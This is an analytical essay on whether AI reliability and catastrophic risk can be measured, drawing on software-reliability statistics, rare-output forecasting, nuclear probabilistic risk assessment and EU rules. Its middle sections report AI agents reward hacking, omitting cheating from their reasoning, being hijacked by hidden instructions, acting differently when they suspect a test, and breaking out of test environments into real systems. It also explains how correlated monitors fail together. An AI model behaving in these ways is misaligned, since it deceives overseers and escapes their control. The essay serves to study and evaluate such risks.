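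A common target for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. If each hour counts as a trial, a manufacturer needs 3 billion failure-free hours to support that claim, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even a system that just met this target would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

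### Why testing alone falls short

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They used a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. Software that just met this target would fail once every 10 billion hours on average. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy running, 114,000 years with ten copies, and 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

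Testers normally fix bugs as they find them, which lowers the failure rate, but the bugs that remain take longer to find because they rarely cause failures. Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating from the falling failure rate, using data from six experimental programs. In one, the rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to under 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would be enough to reach the required rate, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. In data that Littlewood and Strigini cite on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

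Redundancy can help, but how much depends on whether failures are independent. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, the majority answer wins, and each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, the system fails once in 93 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the rate could be anything from zero to about one failure in 93 hours.

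In the best-known experiment on this question, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being harder than others, so that programs written by teams that never communicate still fail on the same ones. This is the software form of a common-cause failure. Checking that three versions are independent enough would require observing their joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

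### Prior evidence, many copies and faster tests

One reply is that engineers usually know something about the software before they test it, including how it was designed, what they have proved about it and how similar products have behaved. Littlewood and Strigini account for this knowledge with Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and updates it as data arrive. For someone with no prior knowledge, t hours of testing without a failure give an even chance of surviving another t hours. In the simplest version of their model, prior knowledge is equivalent to b extra hours of failure-free testing, so there is an even chance of surviving another b + t hours. An engineer who tests for 1,000 hours without a failure and wants to claim an even chance of surviving a million more therefore needs prior knowledge equivalent to 999,000 hours of testing, which means nearly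 all the support for the claim comes from the prior.

A prior that strong is hard to justify. If a development method has succeeded in all n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten straight successes, the next product has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short.

In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) examine how to use a claim that an expert is confident in but not certain of. Suppose the expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses. In the worst case, there is a 1% chance that the system always fails, so the chance of failure on the next use could be as high as about 1%. As in the formula for flawed arguments, the doubt contributes far more to this figure than the claimed failure rate does.

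Another reply is to run many copies at once. Telephone switches in the American Bell system reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, which could be shown without laboratory tests because the switches accumulated thousands of hours of service every day. This reply is stronger for AI than for aircraft, because a million copies of a model running continuously would log 3 billion hours in about four months. But that evidence arrives only after release, when the public is already exposed to whatever the tests missed. The Bell system also had a large outage in January 1990, after years of good reliability figures.

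Testing can also run faster than real use. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if testers can check each input in a tenth of a second. They considered such systems too slow to be relevant to aircraft. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, but unlikely to be practical in every case.

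Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main problem was now whether testers could trust the simulator to be faithful and the program that marks each answer to be correct. They still thought their original message held. They also objected to readers who said they had set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence testers can collect.

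### "Bounding the Black Box"

None of this was about neural networks, but regulators now have to decide what evidence of reliability to accept from the networks' developers. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes a two-stage certificate.

In the first stage, a public authority chooses the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of conditions the system must handle, ε. For a car's emergency braking system, that range might include glare, a scratched lens and an ageing sensor. Levy and Perl argue that engineers cannot derive δ, and compare it to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate.

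In the second stage, the developer measures the system against those numbers without needing to look inside it. A tool called RoMA takes an image that the network classifies correctly and makes many randomly altered copies within the permitted range. For each copy, it records the network's confidence in the wrong answer it rates highest. If these values fit a bell curve, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the sample. A companion tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many images of one kind, such as pedestrians, and adds a margin for sampling error.

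The system passes only if the total is no more than δ. The certificate states, at a chosen level of confidence, that the probability of failure within the tested range is at most δ. It does not apply to inputs outside that range, so Levy and Perl want a monitor on board to detect them and trigger a safe fallback. The certificate also excludes deliberate attacks, and any material update to the system requires a new one. gRoMA starts from images the network already gets right, so a pedestrian whom the network misses in perfect conditions would not count as a failure.

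For their braking example, Levy and Perl borrow aviation's one in a billion per hour. The sampling margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires

n = ln(1/α) ÷ (2 × margin²)

images for a confidence of 1 − α. The margin can't exceed δ, so at 99% confidence n is at least 2.3 × 10¹⁸. A computer that processed a million images a second would need about 73,000 years. The same formula asks for only about 23,000 images if δ is one in 100. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative, and they describe the braking example as a proof of concept, leaving the certification of a real deployed system to future work. The procedure looks usable for modest targets, but it doesn't escape the arithmetic of 1993.

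RoMA also fits language models poorly. When researchers imitated typing errors by changing single characters, the confidence values often failed the test for a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer held. The estimates were still close. In one exhaustive check, RoMA estimated a model's robustness at 94.44%, and the true figure was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is harmless if the target is one failure in 20, but it is more than a million times larger than a target of one in a billion.

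### Estimating behaviour too rare to sample

A language model produces each answer with some probability, so a tester can sometimes find out how close a harmless answer came to being harmful, as well as whether the model passed or failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used these probabilities to forecast failures that a small test would miss.

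Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model responds to it with a particular unwanted behaviour. This probability is tiny for most queries, and much of the danger comes from the few for which it is largest. They found that the largest elicitation probability rises with the number of queries, and that each tenfold increase in queries shrinks its negative logarithm by roughly the same factor.

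Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of e⁻¹⁶, or one in nine million, and the worst in 1,000 has e⁻⁸, or one in 3,000. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have e⁻⁴, about one in 55, and the worst in 100,000 will have e⁻², about one in seven. A developer who had seen only 1,000 harmless answers would have a reason to delay the release.

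Jones and colleagues fitted this relationship to the ten highest values in each small test, then compared the forecasts with up to 90,000 further queries. The queries asked several Claude models for dangerous chemical and biological information. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true worst case 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts came that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low and so understated the risk. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the extremes, was too low 72% of the time.

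They did a similar exercise with multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, varying the instructions that told the model what kind of assistant to be. Their forecasts of how often those instructions would produce a bad choice were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. They note that choosing an answer to a multiple-choice question is quite different from acting on it.

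Small probabilities also add up. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues can also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of a factor of about 20. Their largest deployments were roughly a thousand times the size of the tests. They expect the same line to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked this. They drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so their results don't show what happens when users start asking for different things.

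The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, has studied a more exact version of the problem. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) specifies precisely which inputs a small language model may receive and compares two kinds of method for estimating how often it will produce a particular rare output.

Importance sampling searches for inputs that cause the rare output, then corrects the estimate for having sought them out. If a tester makes the risky inputs 10,000 times more common than they really are, and the output appears once in 100 trials, its true rate is about one in a million. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the scores the model gives each possible output, and extends it to the point where the rare output would score highest. Both methods did better than plain sampling,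 and importance sampling did best. But if its search misses a whole class of dangerous inputs, the estimate will probably be too low, and the result will not show the error. Wu and Hilton conclude that stronger guarantees about worst-case behaviour will need new methods.

Two papers from 2026 continue this work. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* addresses probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion by breaking a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If each of nine steps has a one-in-ten chance given the step before, the whole event has a probability of one in a billion, and a tester can estimate each step from a thousand or so samples. The paper also proposes a way to score such estimates, because an estimate that is too low hides a real failure and one that is too high wastes auditors' time. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*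 estimates how often a given agent will fail on one fixed input. This complements the work of Jones and colleagues, who vary the input, but a tester still has to combine the estimate with how often such inputs occur.

### How often models cheat

These methods are not yet necessary for one kind of misbehaviour, cheating on tasks, because current AI agents do it often enough for testers to count the cases.

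In December 2026, Gray Swan, a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, launched a public tracker with 17 sets of tests (Gray Swan, 2026). One set measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the rate over 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan also does private testing for AI companies, but it pays for the public tests itself and publishes the results for others to check.

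A rate of 0.8% is one run in 125. It is less certain than it looks, because repeating a scenario gives more information about that scenario but none about others. If a model cheated in none of 25 scenarios, the exact form of the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 11% on the share of scenarios of that general kind in which it would cheat.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the same models in September. It gave agents difficult assignments, made clear that the work should be honest, and left them a way to cheat, such as a file with the answer. The table compares the models that appear in both sets of results. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also lists these Gray Swan figures.

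| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench, overall | CheatBench, lowest and highest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11.2% | 0% and 62% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 77.9% | 15% and 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% | 5% and 100% |

(The last column leaves out flattery, which CheatBench scores differently.)

Both sources show Claude Opus 5.5 cheating much less than the other two models, but they differ on which of those two is worse. The spread between task categories matters more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in creative writing but cheated in 62% of mathematical research tasks, so its overall rate depends on how many of each a tester includes. A small change of wording can also affect the rate. Cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues replaced one sentence in a chess task, so that it asked the model to show skill against other players instead of beating the best chess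 programs.

Littlewood and Strigini likewise pointed out that ordinary software has a failure rate only in a particular environment. Phan and colleagues add that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in every model it checked. In its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), an automated monitor read the records of cybersecurity tests and flagged actions that broke the rules. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Asking the models doesn't help much, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs for each of five models. Had any of the five shown no detected cheating in 475 independent runs, the results would have supported an upper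 limit of about 0.6% on its cheating rate.

### Users, updates and test awareness

A failure rate measured in tests applies to ordinary use only if the assumptions behind the rule of three hold, and most of them are doubtful for AI.

Random trials are a poor model of users who are looking for failures. Aircraft software encounters bad weather by chance, but someone who wants a forbidden answer keeps trying and learns from each refusal. Gray Swan measured how often instructions hidden in a document or web page could take over an agent within 15 attempts. The rate was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 0.15% of the time against Argon and 17% against Nemotron. Real attackers do better than independent attempts would, and iAfrica reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse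 weakened under sustained pressure. A prompt that occurs once in a billion random conversations can also become common overnight if whoever finds it posts it online.

Frequent updates are a problem because a failure-free record describes only the version that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bug fix can introduce a new fault of unknown severity, so developers have to run the new version to regain confidence in it. If a company updates its model every month and the model handles a million conversations a day, each version handles about 30 million. Even if none of them goes wrong, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 10 million. Earlier versions provide some prior evidence, but how much depends on how similar the new model is, and nobody has a good measure of that similarity.

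A model may also recognize that it is being tested. If it behaves better during tests it recognizes, even many test runs without failures are weak evidence about ordinary use. Training can encourage this behavior. According to Phan and colleagues, Anthropic rolled back a training run in which agents had learned to address reviewers their instructions never mentioned, apparently performing for an examiner they expected.

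The direct evidence on cheating is less clear. In CheatBench, agents that said they suspected an honesty test did not cheat less than the others. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that suspicion didn't lower the measured rates. But finding the bait may make an agent suspicious, and it also gives the agent the chance to cheat, so the comparison can't show that suspicion has no effect. The comparison also misses any suspicion that agents don't write down, and AISI found that models often left their cheating out of their written reasoning. In one CheatBench run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's file and opened it in the next step.

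### When a test reaches the real world

Between July and September 2026, several AI companies disclosed that agents under test had reached real outside systems. OpenAI's agents, running with reduced safeguards, compromised the company's own research infrastructure and then broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic reported four incidents in a September document, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The testers had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real.

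In a milder case at AISI, a mistake in setting up a test made the task impossible. The model kept looking for a way to cheat and eventually tried to get into the institute's testing systems from outside, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against weaker defences.

In the Anthropic and AISI cases, the actual test differed from the one the testers had described. A statistical certificate depends on an accurate description, because n clean runs support a claim only about the conditions in which they happened. Levy and Perl's monitor is meant to detect when a deployed system leaves its certified range, and these incidents suggest that the tests need a monitor too.

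To rule out a failure rate of p, a tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure. If the system does fail at that rate, those trials will produce three failures on average. In a flight simulator these would be simulated crashes, but if the failure is an agent breaking out of its test environment, they would be real break-ins unless something else stops them. A developer therefore has to trust the containment before testing the agent, and the containment has its own failure rate.

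## Numerical risk targets and probabilistic risk assessment

AI containment usually consists of several safeguards. Testers can often measure how frequently each one fails, even when it is impractical to measure how often all of them fail together. Nuclear engineers had a similar problem. Meltdowns were too rare for engineers to measure their frequency directly, so they calculated it from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. This method, probabilistic risk assessment, now supports numerical limits on reactor accidents, and several groups have tried to adapt it to AI.

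### Fault trees and event trees

Probabilistic risk assessment uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next, branching wherever a safeguard might work or fail. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to its possible causes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The event tree then branches on whether emergency cooling works, and a fault tree gives the probability that it fails. Emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail or if it loses power. If each pump fails to start 5% of the time, independently of the other, both fail 0.25% of the time. If the power fails 0.75% of the time, emergency cooling fails about 1% of the time. A broken pipe therefore leads to core damage about once in 100,000 reactor-years.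 If the containment building then leaks in one case out of ten, radioactive material escapes about once in a million reactor-years.

Engineers multiply the probabilities of failures when an accident requires all of them, and add the probabilities when any one failure is enough, as long as they are small. A full assessment repeats this for every accident sequence the analysts can think of and adds up the results.

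### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

The NRC published the first full assessment of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. A team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, analysed two American plants and estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The team estimated that its accident probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five. The study's summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from falling meteorites.

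After heavy criticism, the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in 1978 that the method was sound and that regulators should use it more. But it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and it judged the uncertainties "greatly understated". Data on many failures were poor, and the analysts had no good way to quantify common-cause failures or predict what operators would do in an emergency. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

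Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation. Rasmussen's team had identified this kind of weakness, even though its estimate of the total risk was unreliable. It had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks regulators had focused on.

Regulators returned to numerical goals in the 1980s. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) cites the American benchmark for reactor designs, which is that core damage should be expected less than once in 10,000 years. Another goal limits the risk of death from reactor accidents to 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans face.

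Worldwide, power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and at least five have melted down, about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years. Most of those reactors were outside the United States, so this doesn't show that American plants miss the benchmark. Three of the five melted down within days of one another, at Fukushima in 2011, because a single tsunami flooded their backup generators.

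### When safeguards fail together

Suppose an AI company has three safeguards to stop an agent from breaking out of a test: a filter on the agent's instructions, a monitor that watches its actions, and a reviewer that must approve risky steps. Each misses one dangerous attempt in ten. If their failures are independent, all three miss one dangerous attempt in a thousand.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that defeats all three at once. That happens on 1% of attempts. Each safeguard also fails for its own reasons 9% of the time, so the chance that all three fail is

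0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107,

or about 1 in 93. A small overlap has made the system nearly eleven times less safe than it looked. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would improve the figure only to about 1 in 99, whereas with independent failures it would reach 1 in 10,000. Halving the overlap would do more good, bringing the risk down to about 1 in 170.

The failures of AI safeguards are likely to overlap. All three safeguards might be language models with similar training data, or even copies of one model, and wording that misleads one could mislead the others. The 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment shared failures even though their programmers had worked separately. A monitor might also repeat the agent's mistake. If an agent wrongly concludes that it is in a simulation, as Anthropic's models did in 2026, a monitor built on the same model could accept the agent's reasoning.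 Attackers make shared failures more likely because they look for a single prompt that defeats every safeguard.

Shared models can also spread a fault between organizations. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of healthcare providers that adopt similar diagnostic models and, as a result, disadvantage the same group of patients.

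Developers can measure the overlap by running the same attacks against every safeguard and counting how often they all fail. In 3,000 attempts, the independent system above would fail about 3 times and the overlapping one about 32 times. The result would apply only to attacks like those in the test.

### Targets for reactors, aircraft and AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, collected limits from several industries.

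| Activity | Event | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airliners | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | (same limit) |
| UK nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | 1 in a million per plant-year |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | Accident with 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in a million per year |
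| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | Accident with 1,000 deaths | 1 in a billion per year | 1 in 100 billion per year |

The limits in the last two rows differ by a factor of 100,000 for the same number of deaths. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few have derived them from costs and benefits. The limits also depend on whether regulators count hazards separately or together. American rocket launches once had limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. A single limit of 100 in a million replaced them, which is close to their sum.

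Wasil and colleagues propose that AI developers should have to show that they keep the probability of each major danger below a limit set by a regulator. As illustrations, they suggest limits of 1 in 100,000 for extreme threats to public safety (loss of control, AI-enabled biological weapons and major cyberattacks), 1 in 10,000 for serious threats to democracy from misinformation, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The burden of proof falls on the developer, as in other high-risk industries.

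The proposed limits don't specify a time period, and it isn't clear whether they apply to each model, each company or the whole industry. If every release is allowed a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing control, and companies release 100 such systems a year, the combined risk could be 1 in 1,000 a year, or about 1% over a decade. It is also unclear how anyone would show compliance. Wasil and colleagues suggest testing models' behaviour and studying their internal workings, but neither produces a probability of catastrophe by itself. By the rule of three, supporting a limit of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, and nobody can run realistic trials of losing control of the world's AI systems. Estimates of the Compton constant try to avoid this problem by using games.

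Stuart Russell has made a similar comparison in talks and interviews. Society expects reactor operators to show that a meltdown is extremely unlikely. Human extinction would be far worse, so he argues that AI developers should have to meet a much stricter standard. Yet the heads of AI companies talk about risks of 10% or more. Dario Amodei once put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe from AI at 10 to 25%. Even 10% spread over ten years is about 1% a year, a hundred times the American benchmark for damage to one reactor core. That factor of a hundred means little because it compares a personal guess with an engineering calculation, but Russell's point about the burden of proof doesn't depend on it.

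Koessler and colleagues are more cautious about such limits. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds but use them mainly to choose capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. For example, a company might decide how large an increase in the risk of a biological attack it would accept, work out how much a model would have to help terrorists to cause that increase, and then test for that ability. Testers can measure what a model can do much more reliably than they can estimate the resulting harm.

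A risk threshold still has advantages over a capability threshold. It measures the risks of cyberattacks and biological attacks in the same units, so a company can see whether it is spending its safety budget sensibly. Companies also have to choose the threshold before they see the results, when it is harder to talk themselves into accepting whatever risk they find. But a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have separate assessors estimate each step of an attack, so that none of them controls the total. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that a government-run project have one team estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint and another manage the risks.

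Many AI risks add to a danger that already exists, so regulators also have to choose a baseline. Koessler and colleagues warn against including competitors' expected models in that baseline, because every company could then justify recklessness by pointing to the others.

### Estimating AI risk in bands

Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, have adapted the reactor method to general-purpose AI. Assessors work forwards from a system's abilities with event trees and backwards from possible harms with fault trees. They then split each scenario into steps, for instance

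P(harm) = P(the ability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone does).

They put each probability in a band, most of them a factor of ten wide. The most likely band runs from even odds to 1 in 10, and the least likely covers anything rarer than 1 in a trillion. They rate how bad the outcome would be on a six-level scale, and a table converts likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9.

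Probability bands are meant to avoid false precision, but the uncertainty grows when they are multiplied. If each of three steps has a probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the probability of the whole scenario lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. If the limit is 1 in 100,000, the scenario could be a hundred times more likely than the limit allows, or ten times less likely.

The report card shows the highest risk level in each category, so that milder scenarios don't dilute the worst one. This is sensible for setting priorities, but it doesn't show the category's total risk. A hundred independent scenarios, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, would together have a nearly 10% chance of producing at least one, yet the report card would show the same risk level as for a single scenario. A careful reader could notice this accumulation from a separate table that counts the scenarios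 at each level.

Wisakanto and colleagues prefer broad coverage to precision because they argue that a mediocre answer to the right question is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their 2025 tool was a spreadsheet in early user testing.

### A ransomware model from start to finish

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has gone further and put numbers on particular scenarios. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of cyberattack, using a method from a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). In each model,

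expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

In one scenario, a gang of about ten people uses ransomware from a larger criminal operation. The gang breaks into a firm of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its public-facing software, steals its data, encrypts its files and demands payment. In the model's baseline, AI gives attackers no real help.

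Murray and colleagues base their estimate of the number of gangs on reports that LockBit, once the most active ransomware operation, had about 190 affiliates. They assume 150 affiliates for each of the three largest operations and 50 for each of five others, or 700 in all. They then assume that about 200 of these are ten-person gangs and that 80 of those attack firms of this size. The last two steps use published survey figures: about 40% of attacks use a second form of extortion, and 29% begin with a software flaw. That leaves about 10 gangs. The survey figures are uncertain, since reports of how often ransomware attacks involve stolen data ranged from 30% to 96%.

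Murray and colleagues made three rough estimates of the number of attempts per year. The gang's working hours would allow about 150. Past successes suggest 350, if one attempt in ten succeeds. A gang that needs a ransom every month to keep up morale would have to make 400. They settled on 200, giving most weight to the first estimate.

An attempt then has to get through nine uncertain technical steps, from breaking in (60%) and running malicious code (50%) to encrypting the files (80%). The most likely values multiply to about 6.4%, noticeably less than the one in ten assumed earlier. With 6.4%, the calculation from past successes would have given about 550 attempts, more than the model's upper estimate. Finally, the victim pays in about 30% of cases. The result is

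10 × 200 × 0.064 × 0.3 ≈ 38 successful attacks a year.

| Input | Most likely value | Range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1–40 | Survey data combined with assumed shares |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75–500 | Judgement, guided by three rough calculations |
| Chance of breaking in | 60% | 25–90% | Judgement, informed by security reports |
| Chance of running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% | Judgement, informed by security reports |
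| Effect of AI on each input | varies | varies | Judgement of nine experts |

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. These nine looked at tasks from two hacking benchmarks and estimated how each input would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then estimated again. A computer drew thousands of random values from the ranges each expert gave and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible losses.

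Small disagreements about each factor grow quickly when the factors are multiplied. With a hypothetical loss of $1 million per successful attack, the baseline is $38 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by 20%, the loss doubles to about $80 million, and if it raises each by 50%, the loss reaches about $190 million. Murray and colleagues present their main results as multiples of the baseline. For this scenario, the experts' average was above the middle half of the results, which means that a minority of very high estimates pulled it up.

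Human experts were too expensive to use for the other eight scenarios, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts instead. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. In two of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 appeared to reduce the risk, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average. A regulator who saw only the final figures could wrongly conclude that AI made those scenarios safer.

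Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They think the comparisons between scenarios and attack steps are more useful, for example in deciding which defences to improve first. They also modelled an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, and found considerably higher risks. AI has improved a great deal since 2025, so those results are probably more relevant now.

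### Are the numbers worth having?

Engineers know how often pumps fail because they have observed thousands of them. AI has no comparable record for its worst dangers, and even ordinary cybercrime is poorly documented because gangs advertise their successes and victims often keep quiet. The risk of an entirely new kind of attack is even harder to estimate. Its baseline is zero attackers and zero attempts, so multiplying that baseline by an estimate of how much AI helps gives zero.

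A neural network also can't be divided into parts with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling a neural network to modelling a control system whose logic might rewrite itself while running. Unlike a pump, a capable AI or a human attacker might look for a branch that engineers left out of the fault tree. Defenders also adapt, but the ransomware model leaves out their response.

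As in the nuclear cases, model error can outweigh a small calculated risk. A company might calculate that its risk of losing control of an AI system is 1 in 100,000, the limit that Wasil and colleagues suggest. But if there is a 10% chance that its risk model is badly wrong, and a 1% risk of losing control in that case, the overall risk is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the limit.

The main reply is that companies already make these judgements without writing them down. Koessler and colleagues point out that anyone who releases a powerful model accepts some level of risk. Suppose a release is worth $10 billion and the catastrophe it might cause would cost $10 trillion. On a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits, the release is justified only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000. An executive who approves it is acting as if that were true, and stating the number lets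 other people ask for the evidence. Murray and colleagues make a similar case for publishing their estimates, because critics can then identify which input they dispute.

This is a good argument for doing the calculation and publishing it, but a much weaker one for letting a company proceed because its total falls below a limit. The NRC made the same distinction in 1979, when it stopped relying on the Reactor Safety Study's overall estimate but kept the method.

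## Safety margins and safety cases in current rules

Developers of the most capable AI models commit to keeping a safety margin if they sign the EU's code of practice, and several AI companies have defined margins of their own. None of these margins sets the kind of numerical limit on total risk that some researchers have proposed. The developer mostly decides how large the margin should be and defends that choice in a written argument.

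### The margin in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the developers of frontier models. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to fulfil them. The experts who led work on its Safety and Security chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the duties that chapter covers.

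Under the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory first divides each large-scale risk, such as loss of control, into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and defined by what a model can do, and at least one must lie above the model's current level. The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". It may develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risk acceptable.

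The margin has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for three kinds of uncertainty. The model may become more capable after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, either because testers failed to draw out everything the model can do or for reasons that have made similar assessments wrong before. People or the model itself may get around the safeguards.

The reference to past assessments resembles the bias correction in criticality analysis. Suppose a company predicted ten models' scores on a test of hacking ability, and the true scores averaged 6 points higher. If the dangerous tier begins at 80, the company should lower its limit on predicted scores to 74, then lower it further to allow for the scatter in its errors.

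The Code doesn't require companies to do this calculation or to give any other number. They may express a risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical". The Code's one example of a numerical estimate contains only placeholders, "X-Y%" and "X-Y EUR damage".

Some vagueness is reasonable, since a single figure is unlikely to suit both biological weapons and loss of control. The NRC can set a minimum margin of 0.02 for everyone because every analyst calculates the same quantity, k. But a requirement to keep an "appropriate" margin hardly constrains a company unless someone else decides what is appropriate.

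The Commission's AI Office has that job. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the office a report that includes details of its margins and the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce the rules from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to models or recalling them. Officials can therefore challenge a margin, but the Code contains no figure to compare it with.

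### Buffers in company frameworks

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, contained a numerical margin measured in effective compute, which combines the computing power that goes into a model with the efficiency of the algorithms. Anthropic would retest its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. The tests were supposed to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level.

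The two numbers fitted together. A model that only just avoided the warning would have a sixth of the dangerous level of effective compute. After growing fourfold it would have two thirds of that level, and the next test would catch it. How long the buffer lasted depended on the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses ninefold growth a year as an illustration. At that rate a sixfold buffer lasts

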